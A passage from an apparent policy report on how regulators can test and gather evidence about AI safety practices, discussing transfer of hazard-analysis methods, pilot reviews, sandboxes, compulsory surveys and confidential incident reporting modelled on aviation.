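Kierans and colleagues describe three positions on how far existing safety methods transfer to AI. Some experts think AI developers can adopt the controls of established safety-critical industries with minor changes. Others have tested this and found that the hazard analysis methods STPA and FMEA reveal hazards in machine learning but need continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable. A third group, whose position Kierans and colleagues favour, would choose a different set of tools for each kind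 of harm.

Before recommending a method from one industry for use in another, a regulator can list the conditions the method depends on, such as frequent events, quick feedback or the ability to reverse a decision. If the second industry lacks one of these conditions, the regulator should try the method on a few systems there before writing it into guidance.

### Pilot reviews, sandboxes and compulsory requests

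Regulators can also run pilot reviews, in which they examine a few real or mock submissions in depth rather than rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own practices. The PRA planned to do this with a sample of banks in the first year after its principles took effect. Pilot reviews show whether people can follow the guidance, but they include too few companies to show how common a problem is.

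In a sandbox, companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules, as in Utah's prescribing pilots. The FCA runs a Supercharged Sandbox and a scheme called AI Live Testing. Most firms at the Bank of England's meetings thought these made a separate sandbox at the Bank or the PRA unnecessary. Sandboxes are good for learning about methods and costs, but their participants are volunteers who know the regulator is watching, so other companies may behave less carefully.

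Regulators can solve the problem of missing answers by making replies compulsory. If a regulator required 200 randomly chosen US hospitals to reply and 71% used predictive AI, the 95% confidence interval for all US hospitals would be about 64% to 77%. The voluntary survey had more than 2,000 usable answers, but without assumptions about the hospitals missing from it, the share using predictive AI could be anywhere from 34% to 86%.

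Companies' answers are harder to manipulate when a regulator requests existing documents instead of opinions. The PRA proposed that banks assess themselves against its principles every year and provide the results on request. The PRA could collect these assessments from every bank covered by the principles, then compare some of them with the banks' model inventories.

Forcing companies to answer questions can also make them more guarded, with lawyers drafting every answer. US aviation reduces this problem by having NASA collect confidential reports of near misses for the FAA, because NASA can't punish anyone. A similar arrangement for AI could give regulators franker accounts of what goes wrong, while inspectors continue to use their legal powers to examine individual companies.
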